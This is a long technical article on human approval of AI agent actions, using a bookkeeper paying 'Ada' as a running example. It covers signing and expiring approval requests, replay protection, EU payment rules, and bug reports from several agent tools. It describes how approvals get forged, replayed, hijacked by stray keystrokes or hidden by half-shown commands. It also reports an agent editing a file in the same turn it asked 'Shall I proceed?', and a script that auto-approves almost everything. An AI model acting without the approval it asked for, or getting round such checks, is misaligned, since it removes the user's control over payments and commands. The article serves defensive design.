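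How much this matters depends on whose money the tool can move. A customer who forges an approval to spend from their own account gains little. In the firm's case, the server holds the firm's bank credentials, so a forged history could let an employee make payments that the model would never have proposed.

AI SDK's optional signature closes this gap. The server uses a secret key to compute a signature (an HMAC) from the tool's name, the call ID and the input, and attaches it to the approval request. Changing 200 to 2,000 in the input makes the signature invalid, and the browser can't produce a new one without the key. If the developer has set a key, the server refuses any approval without a valid signature. Otherwise, approvals work as before. The setting's name still begins with "experimental".

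Until version 7.0.36, AI SDK joined the three items with line breaks before signing them. Because a tool name or call ID can itself contain a line break, two different sets of items could produce the same text and therefore the same signature. Vercel replaced this with an encoding that produces different text for each set.

The three signed items don't include a time, a record of use or the user. Judging by these items alone, a signature from last week is as valid as one from a minute ago, and the same signed approval can pass twice. The server signs the request before the bookkeeper sees it, so the signature doesn't cover the answer. It proves that the server asked about paying Ada 200 euros, but the browser still supplies the word "approved". A malicious script on the page could wait for a genuine request and approve it. A firm that uses the signature for payments still needs the expiry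 check and the used-approval record from the database code shown earlier.

AI SDK also guards against changes the developer makes while a request awaits approval. A schema can transform the input the model gives a tool, for example by filling in "euros" when the model gives no currency. When the approval arrives, AI SDK repeats the transformation and checks that the result matches the approved input. If the developer has changed the default to dollars in the meantime, the results differ, and AI SDK does not replace the approved value with the new one.

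### MCP's sealed record

MCP has the same problem, since its servers may also keep nothing between requests. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes the method introduced in the 28 July 2026 version. A server that needs an answer ends the tool call with a question and a piece of text called `requestState`. The client puts the question to the user, then repeats the original call with the answer and the unchanged text. The server can use that text to recover what it needs to know about the first attempt. The new version no longer supports the earlier method, in which the server sent its own request to the client.

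Because the text passes through the client, the server must treat it as if an attacker had written it. If the text affects what the server allows, the server must protect it against tampering, for instance with an HMAC. The protocol recommends that the protected text also include the user's identity, a short expiry time, and the name of the original request with a digest of its important parameters. The server should check each of these when the call comes back.

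For Ada's payment, the digest would cover the amount and the account. If the client repeated the call with 2,000 euros and the text made for 200, the server would detect the mismatch and refuse the call. A colleague couldn't use the bookkeeper's text, and the bookkeeper couldn't use it the next day. The protocol recommends these three items, which cover more than AI SDK's signature, but a server can omit them all and still comply. Each developer also has to decide which parameters are important.

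### The European rule for payments

The dynamic linking rule described earlier ties a payment's authentication code to the amount and the payee. The European Commission's regulation adds two requirements that the software above leaves at least partly to the developer. The payment provider may accept each code only once. It must also protect the authenticity and integrity of the information that the payer sees, from the creation of the code to its use. A bank therefore has to take measures against a fault that makes the page display "20 euros" for a payment of 200. AI SDK's signature on a request would remain valid despite such a fault.

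The regulation doesn't prescribe a method. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has explained that the code doesn't have to be computed on the payer's device. The regulation requires providers to test their security measures periodically and have independent auditors review them, but its text alone can't show how well the measures work.

The rule is looser for a batch of payments, where the code only has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. If the bookkeeper authorises 200 euros for Ada and 50 for Ben, a code tied only to the total and the payees would still match 50 euros for Ada and 200 for Ben, because the total is 250 either way. A bank can prevent this by binding each amount separately, and a developer who lets people approve several tool calls at once can do the same.

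The regulation also allows several kinds of standing permission, all narrower than "always approve this tool". A provider may skip strong authentication for later payments in a series if the amount and the payee stay the same, but not when the payer creates or changes the series. It may also skip it for payees on a list that the payer has set up with strong authentication, whatever the amount. For remote payments of up to 30 euros each, it may skip authentication until the payments reach a total of 100 euros or five in a row. A developer could set similar limits for an agent, for example by letting "always allow" cover payments to Ada of up to 200 euros a month.

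The bookkeeper might not benefit from dynamic linking. Providers are allowed to skip strong authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure, and a server that pays a firm's bills could use such a system. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its positions on a new payments law on 29 October 2026, but that the texts still needed Parliament's approval. The new law would extend checks that a payee's name matches the account number, which addresses a case that binding to the name "Ada" does not cover.

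### Waiting for days or months

AG-UI makes the deadline optional, and LangGraph waits indefinitely unless the application sets a limit. Cloudflare's workflows are designed to wait for months or years without keeping an agent running, and each wait can have a timeout. Cloudflare's expense sample sets a timeout of seven days, after which the workflow reports that it is escalating the claim to a manager and stops with an error. Another sample schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation after 24. Cloudflare also has a separate approval method for calls made by model-written code, in which requests expire at a time the developer configures.

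The expense sample checks the amount before the wait and later processes the values it checked. The approver's answer contains no new values, so the approver can't accidentally release a different amount. But the workflow doesn't check for other changes after the wait, and after seven days someone may have paid the claim another way. LangChain tells developers to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long interrupt, before the agent changes anything. This is also right for Ada's invoice, although developers using LangGraph must write the check themselves.

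The software may change during a long wait. When OpenAI's toolkit saves a paused run, it stores the conversation's state and the decisions made so far, but the application supplies the agent's code when the run resumes. The toolkit finds the agent by its name. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a call to `transfer`, and before the run resumes, the developer changes that tool to send instant payments, which the firm can't recall. The name and arguments are the same, so a digest of them would match. OpenAI recommends that developers store a version number with the saved run and, if necessary, keep two versions of the toolkit installed so that old runs continue under the old code. Including the tool's version in the digest would at least reveal the change.

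A lasting approval makes this worse because the toolkit saves it with the run. "Always approve" for `transfer` would also apply to the new code, even for calls the agent has not yet proposed. OpenAI's guide sets no time limit for a saved run or the approvals in it.

A long wait can also make a valid approval fail. According to AI SDK's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError*, the server rejects a signed approval if the developer has since replaced the secret without a period in which both old and new secrets are accepted. A firm that changes its secrets this way on the first of each month would lose every request still open at the change. This is safe because no money moves, but the bookkeeper has to approve the payments again. The firm could avoid this by accepting the old secret for as long as a request may stay open.

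### The same answer twice

AG-UI requires that repeating an answer be safe when the thread, interrupt, status and payload are all the same, and it lets the agent decide how to ensure this. The rule doesn't cover two different answers, such as a rejection on the phone and an approval on the laptop, so the application needs its own rule for those.

TanStack's mode without server storage lacks replay protection. It also can't guarantee that an approved call runs exactly once, or that several copies of the server agree on what has happened. If the browser sends Ada's approval twice and the messages reach two copies of the server, each can rebuild the request, find the approval valid and make the transfer.

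If the developer adds storage for the server's state, TanStack saves the full set of requests before the page learns that the run has paused. TanStack also offers *delivery durability*, which lets a page catch up on messages it missed when its connection dropped. It does not protect against repeats, because it can deliver "request 17 is waiting" a second time and keeps no record of whether someone has used the approval.

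MCP's documentation similarly warns that the same protected text can work more than once before it expires, even if it includes the user, the expiry time and the digest. If an action must happen only once, the server has to enforce that, which requires storing some state. A short expiry leaves less time for a repeat but may not prevent one, because two clicks on a poor connection may arrive a second apart.

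### New messages during a pause

While the payment to Ada is awaiting approval, the bookkeeper may type something else into the chat. If the agent then started another run, it could propose a second payment to Ada without knowing the result of the first. AG-UI requires any input on the thread to include answers to the open interrupts. TanStack's client rejects ordinary input during a pause to prevent a second branch of the conversation.

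Blocking new messages also stops a typed "ok" from reaching the agent as a separate instruction, but it prevents the bookkeeper from asking "which translation is this for?" before deciding. With AG-UI, the page could send the question together with a cancellation, and the agent would then explain and propose the payment again. This requires an extra approval request, but the new one will be current. A developer could also put the invoice on the card so that the bookkeeper has less to ask.

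In MCP, the answers and the `requestState` apply only to the repeated call, and the client may send other requests in parallel. This fits a protocol for single tool calls, but an application that needs the whole conversation to wait has to arrange that separately.

In the table below, "none stated" means that the documentation contains no rule, though an application can still add one. The TanStack row applies to the mode without server storage, and the AI SDK row applies when the developer has switched on signatures.

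| System | How it finds the request | What ties the answer to the arguments | Expiry | Reuse | New input during a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-UI, current rules | Interrupt ID on the same thread | A reference to the tool call | Optional; a late answer gives an error | Repeating the same answer must be safe | Error unless it addresses all open interrupts |
| AG-UI, 1.0 draft | Interrupt ID from the latest paused run | A reference to the tool call | Optional; an expired request can only be abandoned | An answer to a run that isn't paused has no effect | Must address all open interrupts |
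| TanStack | Call ID, run and generation | Schema hashes; the values come from the browser | None stated | No guarantee | The client rejects it |
| AI SDK | Approval ID | A signature over tool name, call ID and input | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The pending item in the saved run | The call in the saved run | None stated | None stated | None stated; partial answers are possible |
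| LangChain's LangGraph | ID across parallel nodes, order within a node | The saved state and the node's code | Waits indefinitely | Code before the interrupt runs again | None stated |
| Cloudflare workflows | Workflow ID | Values stored in the workflow | Optional timeout | None stated | None stated |
| Model Context Protocol | The repeated call and a key for each question | A recommended digest of important parameters | Recommended, short | The server must prevent it where it matters | Other requests can continue |
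| European Commission regulation | Authentication code | The amount and the payee | No fixed period for the code | Each code works once | Not covered |

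## Bug reports of lost, mismatched and outdated approvals

In most of the bug reports here, the person meant to answer an approval request, but the software lost the answer, refused it or acted on it twice. Stray keystrokes and stolen focus are a separate problem, because they can approve an action nobody meant to approve.

A bug report can establish that a fault occurs in a particular version, but not how often, because nobody counts the approvals that worked. Users are also more likely to report faults that are easy to notice. A frozen prompt stops the agent, so the user may complain within minutes. If a payment goes out a second time without a prompt, the user may learn of it from a bank statement weeks later and never connect it to the approval. Double payments could therefore be the more common fault even if a forum has many reports of frozen prompts and few of double payments.

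How far an explanation of a bug can be trusted also depends on who found the cause. Maintainers, the people responsible for a program's code, can trace a fault and test a repair, while most users see only the screen and perhaps an error message. Cloudflare's maintainers documented the faults in their software by fixing them. The explanations for Microsoft's framework come from an outside guide whose author tested one of them. The accounts of Google's Antigravity and OpenAI's Codex come only from users.

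### A "yes" that stops halfway

An agent built with the Microsoft Agent Framework toolkit can run on the developer's own server or as a *hosted agent* on Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service. With a hosted agent, the bookkeeper's click has to pass through an adapter, a program that translates between AG-UI messages and Foundry's format.

*Human-in-the-loop approvals*, a guide for developers who combine the framework with CopilotKit, describes how approval should work. The hosted agent sends an approval request with an ID, and the page shows a card. The agent runs the tool only after the answer returns to it as an approval response. But the framework's standard adapter resolves the request itself and never forwards the answer. The bookkeeper clicks Approve and the assistant replies as usual, but Ada gets no money. This bug is issue 6652 in the framework's public tracker and was still open in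 mid-2026.

An earlier report, issue 3034 (*Tool not executed after approval in Human-in-the-loop*), describes a similar symptom. TsukasaIshimura was building a web application with the framework and CopilotKit, following the published samples, and the tool apparently did not run after the user approved the call. The two reports may have different causes. In issue 6652, the assistant replies as usual even though the tool never runs, so a developer testing approvals should check the affected record, such as the invoice, rather than the chat.

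An answer can also get lost when the page and the server use different field names. CopilotKit lets the page send any JSON as the answer, and the server's code determines what counts as a "yes". The sample server code in *Human-in-the-loop approvals* checks for a field called `accepted`. If the page sends `approved: true` instead, nothing happens and no error appears. A developer could easily cause this by combining sample code from two sources, since the AG-UI example shown earlier uses `approved`. If the server checked each answer against a schema and reported mismatches, the mistake would show up on the first click.

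The guide includes a procedure for telling such faults apart by their symptoms:

| What the developer sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An error message that a function call has no output | The agent uses a model client that cannot resume approvals on Foundry |
| No card appears | The page has not registered the tool's name, or the developer has not marked the tool as needing approval |
| A click on Approve does nothing, without an error | The page and the server use different field names |
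| The assistant replies, but the record is unchanged | The answer never reached the hosted agent |
| The tool runs again on a later turn | The hosted agent has repeated an approved call |
| The card disappears when the run ends | The final copy of the messages differs from the live events |

A missing approval card may be the most urgent of these symptoms, because a tool that the developer forgot to mark as needing approval runs immediately. In Python, the framework needs two settings, one on the tool and one on the wrapper around the agent.

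### One approval, two payments

According to *Human-in-the-loop approvals*, issue 6851 concerns a hosted agent that correctly runs a tool call the user has approved, then runs it again after an unrelated message. For example, a bookkeeper approves a payment of 200 euros to Ada, gets the receipt and asks how many invoices are still open. The agent answers the question and also pays Ada another 200 euros. No approval card appears for the second payment, and nothing in the chat shows that it happened.

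The cause is how the service links turns. Each response from the hosted agent has an ID, and the next request can include it as `previous_response_id` to give the agent the earlier conversation. If that earlier response resolved an approval, the service runs the approved tool again, whatever the new message asks for.

The guide's author found this by sending requests directly to the hosted agent, without AG-UI or CopilotKit. The tool still ran twice, so the fault can occur without either program. This is better evidence than a description of what appeared on screen, but it is one developer's test, not a finding by Microsoft.

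As a workaround, the developer can discard the ID of any response that resolved an approval. The next turn starts without that ID, so the agent loses a little of the conversation. Foundry can also keep a conversation as a stored object instead of a chain of IDs. The guide warns developers to test this method separately rather than assume it is safe.

The guide recommends keeping a permanent test in which the tool adds one to a counter. The tester approves the call once and then sends several unrelated messages, after which the counter must still be at one. If the tester rejects the call, the counter must not change. A test that ends with the receipt would miss this fault because the first payment is correct.

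A developer who fixes the first Microsoft fault can run into the second. The standard adapter never forwards approvals, so the hosted agent has no approved call to repeat. Once the developer adds code to forward them, payments go through, but the next message may trigger one of them again. A payment tool that checked a record of used approvals would reject the repeat, because request 17 would already be in a final state.

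Issue 6851 and the related issue 6828 were open in July 2026. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a Python release, version 1.26.0 of 13 November 2026, that strengthens "approval and replay safety". That description is too general to show that Microsoft has fixed either execution fault. The guide advises developers to remove the workaround only when Microsoft has closed the issues and the counter test passes without it.

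### Refusals that the library would not accept

Cloudflare's `ai-chat` library gives each tool call a state, with names like those in MUI's list. The ambiguous name `approval-responded` led to a fault, reported in issue 955 in Cloudflare's tracker.

When someone refused a tool call, the library set its state to `approval-responded` instead of `output-denied`. The next time the library prepared the conversation for the model, it treated the call as unfinished and included no result. Some model providers, including Anthropic, require a result for every tool call, so they would reject the conversation. Cloudflare corrected the state in version 0.1.4 and added tests for refusals.

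The same issue also reported that the library's `addToolOutput` function, which supplies a tool's result from the page, worked only while the call was in the state `input-available`. A call that needs approval is already in the state `approval-requested` when the card appears. So if the bookkeeper refused Ada's payment and typed "I paid her by hand this morning", the library would reject that explanation when the page sent it as the tool's result, as Vercel recommends for AI SDK.

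threepointone, in *feat(ai-chat): support addToolOutput for approval states and custom denial messages*, made the function work in both approval states and let the page mark the result as an error with its own text. This change was also part of version 0.1.4. It further allowed the conversation to continue after a refusal if the developer had switched on automatic continuation, so that the model could learn of the refusal and suggest something else.

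These findings come from the maintainers, who reported the cause and the repair together. They also point to a risk in the state machine described earlier, which rejects any event its table doesn't list. If the developer leaves out a valid state-event pair, the server will reject legitimate answers as well as late ones. In Cloudflare's case, the omission affected refusals and no tool ran against anyone's wishes, but a user who finds that clicking Reject breaks the conversation has a reason to click Approve next time.

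Version 0.1.6 fixed a bug in which an outdated browser copy of a tool call could erase the tool's output. The server could already have the output when the browser sent its copy, still marked `approval-responded`. Cloudflare changed the library to keep the server's output when it merges the two. Without this fix, the receipt for Ada's payment could disappear from the conversation, and a model given an approved payment with no receipt might propose the payment again.

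Cloudflare's *Agents Changelog* (2026) records a later fix, released on 23 March, that queues new user messages and the continuation of earlier tool calls so that they never stream at the same time. Without such a fix, the bookkeeper could approve Ada's payment, immediately type another question and have two pieces of agent work running at once in the same conversation.

### Prompts that lose the waiting step

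Antigravity is Google's code editor with a built-in agent. In *Error waiting for user input*, a user of version 1.23.2 (built 16 April 2026) on Windows 10 reports that a permission prompt sometimes disappears or becomes disconnected from the agent's work. The agent then displays "Waiting for user input" indefinitely, and the user has no way to provide any. The editor's error log contained the message "input not registered for step 490".

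That message, a single line in a log, suggests that the editor sent an answer for step 490 while the program running the agent had no record of a question at that step. The user noticed that the fault often occurred when the agent read or edited several files in a large project, but didn't find out why the record was missing. The user's account includes no reply or fix from Google.

Other users had the same symptom without the error message. One user in *Waiting for user input*, a thread by Linux users, traced it to the agent's file search tool. The permission buttons often failed to appear when the agent called this tool, but once a search had succeeded, later searches in the same session worked. This user told the agent to search in other ways. Someone else went back to version 1.21.9 and reported that it worked, while another found that older versions forced an update before opening a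 chat.

One person in the thread posted a longer fix that included settings to approve every command automatically. Another replied that none of the options worked and asked whether anyone really wanted the editor to have that permission. Frozen prompts can make an agent less safe, even though it does nothing while frozen. If prompts freeze daily, some people will switch off approvals to get their work done, which removes the control for every other command too.

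Several users got past a frozen prompt by typing a message. In *Antigravity gets stuck on "Waiting for user input" during file search*, typing "continue" in the chat box got the agent moving again, while the editor's Continue button only repeated the frozen search. In *Agent got stuck at this point, CONFIRM button does not proceed*, neither the Confirm nor the Deny button worked, but the agent carried on after the user wrote that they wanted to confirm the last step.

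Neither account shows what the typed text did. The editor may have treated it as approval of the waiting step, or the agent may have dropped that step and started again. The difference hardly matters for a file search, but for a payment the server should close the stuck request and open a new one, because "continue" doesn't identify a payee or an amount.

A user on Ubuntu reported a different error in *Agent fails to execute terminal commands with "unexpected user interaction type: not permission"*. Even a one-line test command failed immediately with the message in the title. The wording suggests that the step expected one kind of answer and received another. The user's explanation is that the software mishandles the permission prompt, but that is also a guess.

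yug_borana (2026) complained on 17 May 2026, in *Please solve "waiting for user input" bug*, that the problem was holding up a lot of work. Google's forum then listed 17 replies and 2,266 views for the Linux thread. These figures suggest that the problem affected more than a few people, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because one person may open a thread repeatedly, many readers may not have the fault, and the forum doesn't record how many prompts worked.

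Prompts also go missing in Cursor, another code editor with an agent. In *Stuck Waiting For Approval*, a user of version 2.4.31 reported that when the agent worked in a separate copy of the project's files, the editor sometimes waited for approval with nothing on screen to approve. The user gave no reliable way to reproduce the fault. It may be a race condition, but the report contains too little detail to tell.

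### Three Allow buttons for one command

In Cursor, the main agent can start *sub-agents*, which work on parts of a task in the background. In *Sub-agent approval buttons shown in 3 places*, a report about Cursor 3.7.19 on macOS, Omry found that a single request from a sub-agent put an Allow button in the conversation, another in a status line above the text box and a third in a pop-up panel. After the user clicked the button in the conversation, the one in the status line stayed for some time. The panel sometimes didn't show the waiting command at all.

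Someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff confirmed the bug in a reply, saying that the three places don't always refresh together. They recommended using the button in the conversation, which stays accurate. The thread contains no fix. The problem is the same as in the earlier phone and laptop case, except that all the copies are in one window.

Omry worried that the leftover buttons would lead people to approve twice, but didn't report any command running twice. If the software approves whatever is pending, a second click could also approve the sub-agent's next command.

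### Half a command on the screen

By January 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had set it to ask before running any command that needed wider access, because their MacBook held private data. In *Approval only showing start of command*, the user describes being asked to approve commands that seemed too simple for what the agent was doing.

As a test, the user then asked Codex to request permission for two commands joined by `&&`, which runs the second if the first succeeds. The first prepared a programming environment and the second printed a sentence. The dialog showed only the first command, but after the user clicked "Approve once", the sentence appeared in the output, so both had run. The record of the finished command also showed only the first part.

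An approval card for a payment with this fault would show "Send 200 euros to Ada?" for a call that also sends 50 euros to Ben. Checks on the server would not catch this, because the call has the right ID and its digest matches what the agent proposed. The error arises when the stored call is converted to text on the screen, so the developer has to test that the dialog displays every part of a long or compound command.

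OpenAI's AI support agent replied that this was a known limitation under review and advised the user not to approve commands they couldn't see in full. That advice is hard to follow if the dialog doesn't show that anything is missing. An AI agent's reply also doesn't count as confirmation by a maintainer. The user's test is stronger evidence because anyone with the same version can repeat it.

An approval can also cover too few of an action's details. In 2026, the developers of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, released security fixes that tied approvals to more of them.

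A different mismatch occurs when the question is only part of the model's text. In *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, an Antigravity user reports that the agent wrote "Shall I proceed?" and edited a file in the same turn, before the user could answer. The user regarded this as a failure of the approval control, but the control may never have been involved. A model can write a question and propose a tool call in one output, and if the user's settings allow that tool without approval, the software runs it. A question in chat text looks much like a real approval request, so an interface should make the two look different.

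### After a restart, or with two requests waiting

A person may take longer to decide than the server keeps the agent in memory. Cloudflare runs each agent in a *Durable Object*, a small program with its own storage, and says it typically removes the object from memory after 70 to 140 seconds without activity. A bookkeeper who spends three minutes looking for Ada's invoice could exceed that.

Version 0.1.0 of the `ai-chat` library addressed this. Cloudflare announced that the approval prompt now survives page reloads and periods when the platform has put the object to sleep. The announcement implies that earlier versions could lose a waiting request then, though it describes no particular incident.

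A full repair has to keep the card and also make its buttons work. The Antigravity user with the unresponsive Confirm button had restarted and updated the editor, and the card was still there, but the button still did nothing. Another user in that thread had sometimes got such a button working by collapsing and reopening the agent's response, and said that in one case the cause was an earlier Confirm button that was still unanswered. That is the closest any of these reports comes to a fault in the order of queued requests, and it rests on one sentence from one user. None of them documents an approval that went to the wrong request in a queue.

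The sample code in *Human-in-the-loop approvals* shows how it could happen. To get around issue 6652, the code remembers which approval request is waiting, but it has room for only one per conversation:

```python
pending[thread_id] = request_id             # fault: one per conversation
pending[(thread_id, card_id)] = request_id  # repair: one per card
```

The variable names here are simplified. Suppose the agent proposes paying 200 euros to Ada and 50 to Ben in the same turn. The code stores request 17 for Ada, then overwrites it with request 18 for Ben. If the bookkeeper approves only Ada's card, the code attaches that "yes" to request 18, and Ben gets 50 euros. The guide reports no such incident, and the sample works as long as the agent asks about one action at a time. The code also appears to hold the ID only in memory, so a restart between the question and the answer would erase it,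 and the approval would again be lost.

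## Reports of approvals the user did not intend

In *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*, a user of Cursor 1.5.5, a version built in August 2025, reports typing a message while the agent worked. A prompt to "checkout files" appeared just as the user went to press Enter to send the message. The keystroke accepted the prompt, and the user says the workspace files were gone. In Git, a program that keeps old versions of files, checking out a file can overwrite the current copy with an older one. That may explain the loss, but the user doesn't quote the command.

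This is one person's account, and Cursor's staff replied only by asking for a short video. The user also wrote that Cursor had fixed the same bug before and that it had come back. In this case the user hadn't given an answer, whereas in the faults described so far an answer got lost on its way to the agent.

### From a keystroke to an approval

*Keyboard focus* determines which part of the screen receives what a person types. With the focus in a chat box, Enter sends the message. With the focus on a button, Enter presses the button. Suppose the bookkeeper is typing "which invoices are still open?" when the agent proposes paying Ada 200 euros:

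| Time | The bookkeeper | The page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Types in the chat box | Keeps the focus in the chat box |
| 2.0 s | Finishes the sentence and moves a finger to Enter | Shows the card for Ada and moves the focus to Approve |
| 2.1 s | Presses Enter | Sends the approval |
| 2.4 s | Notices the card | Shows "Approved" |

The approval passed every check on the server. The outcome depended on the *default button*, which Enter presses if the person chooses nothing else. If the default had been Reject, pressing Enter would have refused the payment, and the agent could have asked again.

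A page can cause the same accident without moving the focus if the developer makes Enter a shortcut for the whole window. That may be what happened in a pre-release of Cursor 3.2.0. *ENTER for search interface conflicts with ENTER for agent approval dialog* describes a user who was pressing Enter to search through the chat when an approval dialog appeared and took the keystroke. The user reported no damage. Cursor's staff said this was the same kind of conflict as one the user had reported earlier and that they were tracking it.

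In Cursor 1.5.8 to 1.5.11, a command that needed approval could also move the focus to the code editor. This happened often, and people who were writing to the agent finished their sentences in their code. Users in the thread *Enter key short cut not working on macOS to run terminal command* disagreed about what should happen instead. Several wanted Enter to approve the command, as it had before, but one person wrote that the pop-up took the focus and that they had run a command unintentionally "several times". The same post appears in another thread, *Agent pop-up conflicts with chat window input UX agonizing pain*, so the two posts count as one report. The staff announced a fix in version 1.6.3 that stopped the focus from moving to the editor but kept Enter as the approval key.

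Keys other than Enter can also do harm. In *Composer hijacks focus (backspaces are evil)*, a Cursor user reports that the focus moved while they were deleting text, and their backspaces erased whole blocks of generated code. They could undo this, but didn't know when to stop because they couldn't tell how many blocks they had erased.

SynapseAI's *VS Code*, an entry in a database of agent errors, summarises issue 37955 in Claude Code's public tracker. According to the summary, if a permission dialog opens in the VS Code extension while the user is typing, pressing Enter, Space, 1 or 2 can approve the action. Typing "120 euros" would press three of those keys. The summary doesn't include which version had the fault or how often users approved something this way.

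SynapseAI suggests a script that answers requests before the dialog can open. It allows every file edit, and every terminal command except those containing `rm -rf` (delete without asking) or `git push --force` (overwrite the shared copy). This prevents accidental keystrokes from answering the dialog, but it also approves almost everything without human review.

A single keystroke can approve more than one action. Claude Code 2.1.235, released in August 2026, fixed a fault in the comment field of a file-edit prompt. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026) reports that pressing Shift+Tab in that field approved the edit and allowed further edits for the whole session. In most forms, Shift+Tab moves back one field.

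Codex has a similar risk in the version described by OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, a comparison of how coding agents ask for permission. Pressing Y at its prompt immediately approves the command. Pressing P, when that option is available, immediately approves both the command and later ones that begin the same way. Someone who starts typing "pay Ada" as the prompt opens might grant this standing permission with the first letter. OpenOxide mentions no delay that would prevent this, but Codex holds a request back while the model's output is still arriving, which avoids some interruptions.

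### Double clicks, moving buttons and vanished explanations

Double-clicking a mouse can cause the same accident. *Add double-click protection to bubbles*, a change to Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, describes a case where the first click on a page opens a permission prompt and the second lands on its Accept button before the person has time to read the prompt.

Buttons can also move after the person has aimed at them. For example, a card might have Approve above Reject and sit below an explanation that is still arriving. If a new line of text pushes both buttons down just as the bookkeeper clicks Reject, the click can land on Approve. None of the agent users above reports this, but it could happen on any chat page that adds text above a card. The page can avoid it by showing the card only once the text is complete, or by reserving a fixed space for the explanation.

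A click meant only to bring a window to the front may also cause an unintended approval. Mozilla's testers found that on Linux, such a click could immediately grant permission to a website, because Firefox handled the click before it detected that the window was active again. Terminal programs used to be safe from stray clicks, but Anthropic has since added mouse support to the permission prompts in Claude Code's full-screen mode.

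Sometimes the user means to press the button but can no longer see the reason for the request. According to SynapseAI's *Auto-scroll hides context when permission dialog appears*, a summary of Claude Code issue 34354, output kept scrolling after a permission dialog opened, so the text explaining the command had left the screen before the user looked at the dialog. The user can scroll back to the explanation, but only if they know there was one.

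Anthropic changed some of this behavior in Claude Code version 2.1.121, from April 2026. Typing no longer moves the scroll position, and users can scroll dialogs that don't fit on the screen, according to the release notes copied by changelogs-info. Since 30 October 2026, Claude Code has also refused approvals from its list of recently blocked calls if the person can't read the full call, even if the only reason is that the terminal window is too short. That rule would have helped with the half-displayed Codex command described earlier, but it applies to this list and not to every prompt.

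### Which request does "yes" answer?

Requiring a typed reply prevents most approvals by stray keystroke, because a user is unlikely to type "pay Ada" by accident. But a reply in ordinary language has no request ID, so the system has to work out which request it refers to.

| Reply | Situation | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | Payments to Ada and Ben are both waiting | Pay Ada, pay Ben, or pay both |
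| "ok, but only the first" | The agent proposed Ada's payment first, but the page lists Ben's at the top | Pay Ada, or pay Ben |
| "go ahead" | After asking about Ada's payment, the agent offered to write a reminder to a client | Pay Ada, write the reminder, or both |

The plain "yes" should release neither payment until the bookkeeper has chosen. Software could apply a fixed rule, such as "it answers the newest request", but the bookkeeper doesn't know the rule and may have started typing before the newest request appeared. "Ok, but only the first" shows that the bookkeeper wants exactly one payment, but not which one. After the change of subject, "Go ahead" most naturally answers the reminder, the last thing under discussion, so Ada's payment should stay open.

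The page could record which cards were on screen when the bookkeeper sent the message. If only Ada's was there, "yes" can't have meant Ben's. The record would help narrow down which card the bookkeeper meant, but it wouldn't show that the bookkeeper was answering a card.

OpenOxide explains that Aider, a coding agent for the terminal, accepts only a few fixed words or their beginnings, such as "y" for "yes", and asks again if it gets any other text, so "ok" approves nothing. Aider asks one question at a time, which leaves little doubt about what a "yes" answers. But pressing Enter without typing anything selects the default, which is usually yes.

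A language model's reading of a typed reply is weaker evidence of consent than a press on a card's button, even though the model would probably read most of these replies as a colleague would. The button carries an ID and a digest that the software fixed before the press, and anyone can later check them against the payment. For a typed reply, the log contains the user's words, such as "ok, but only the first", and the model's interpretation. An auditor has to interpret the words again and may reach a different conclusion, as might another model or the same model with a longer conversation.

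Other text in the conversation could also influence how the model interprets a vague "fine" from the bookkeeper, such as an invoice that says "the customer has confirmed this payment". If the model that proposed the payment also decides whether the bookkeeper agreed to it, this is close to self-approval, which the *PCM* protocol rejects.

Buttons aren't always practical, however. The owner may be on the phone, driving, or answering by text message, and some people control their computer by voice. A sentence can also express a condition that two buttons can't, such as "yes, if that's the corrected invoice". If people have to go back to a web page to approve a payment, it may wait all day, or the firm may give the agent standing permission to avoid the trouble.

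A workable compromise is to let the model interpret the reply but not approve anything. The model might interpret "ok, but only the first" as probably meaning Ada. The server then writes a confirmation prompt from its own record, such as "Reply PAY 17 to send 200 euros to Ada, account ending 4402". Ordinary code compares the answer with request 17 and its stored digest. In a phone call, the software could read out the payee and ask the owner to say the amount. This adds an exchange, and speech recognition can get a number wrong, so the software should read the amount back before it pays.

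### How browsers came to delay their buttons

Browser makers had to deal with accidental approvals twenty years before makers of coding agents did, because attackers could cause them on purpose. *Race conditions in security dialogs* (Ruderman, 2004) describes a web page that asks visitors to type "only" to prove they are human. When the visitor types "n", the page tries to install software, which opens a security dialog. The final "y" then presses Yes. In another version, the page persuades the visitor to double-click the spot where the Yes button will appear. The flaw affected Mozilla, Internet Explorer and Opera, and could let a site run any program on the visitor's computer.

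Mozilla responded with an *activation delay*, which kept the button that allowed the installation inactive for three seconds after the dialog appeared. In his blog version of the same article, Ruderman added that skilled users were the most at risk because they type and double-click faster than they react to something unexpected. Some of them had set the delay to zero because they thought it was meant to make them read the dialog. One replied that a line of text giving the real reason would have helped.

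Ruderman had pushed for the delay but later doubted it. In *Replace delay in security dialogs with something else*, he listed ways around it. A beginner, or someone the site has asked to copy a paragraph from a book, may be looking at the keyboard and miss the dialog. A busy game can hide the dialog on a large screen. The delay also conflicted with accessibility guidelines, and another contributor pointed out that a countdown inside an inactive button confused screen reader users. Ruderman proposed a reserved key combination, Ctrl+Shift+E, which would be harder for a site to trick users into pressing. Mozilla has left the proposal open.

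A delay helps only if it runs while the person can see the prompt. During work on Firefox 3, lcamtuf reported in *file action dialog controls vulnerable to refocus race* that a site could open a file dialog, cover it with another window, and uncover it once the dialog's button was active. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-2609* (2024) records a similar flaw, in which the delay on Firefox's permission prompts could run out while the window was not in focus. Mozilla fixed this flaw in Firefox 124.

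Restarting the delay whenever the window returns to the front isn't always enough. In *PopupNotifications Clickjacking*, sas.kunz got the user to click quickly in a small window, which then closed and exposed a permission prompt. Firefox's 500-millisecond delay ended before the user stopped clicking. The developers wanted to start the delay once the user had seen the prompt, but operating systems don't reliably report whether one window partly covers another.

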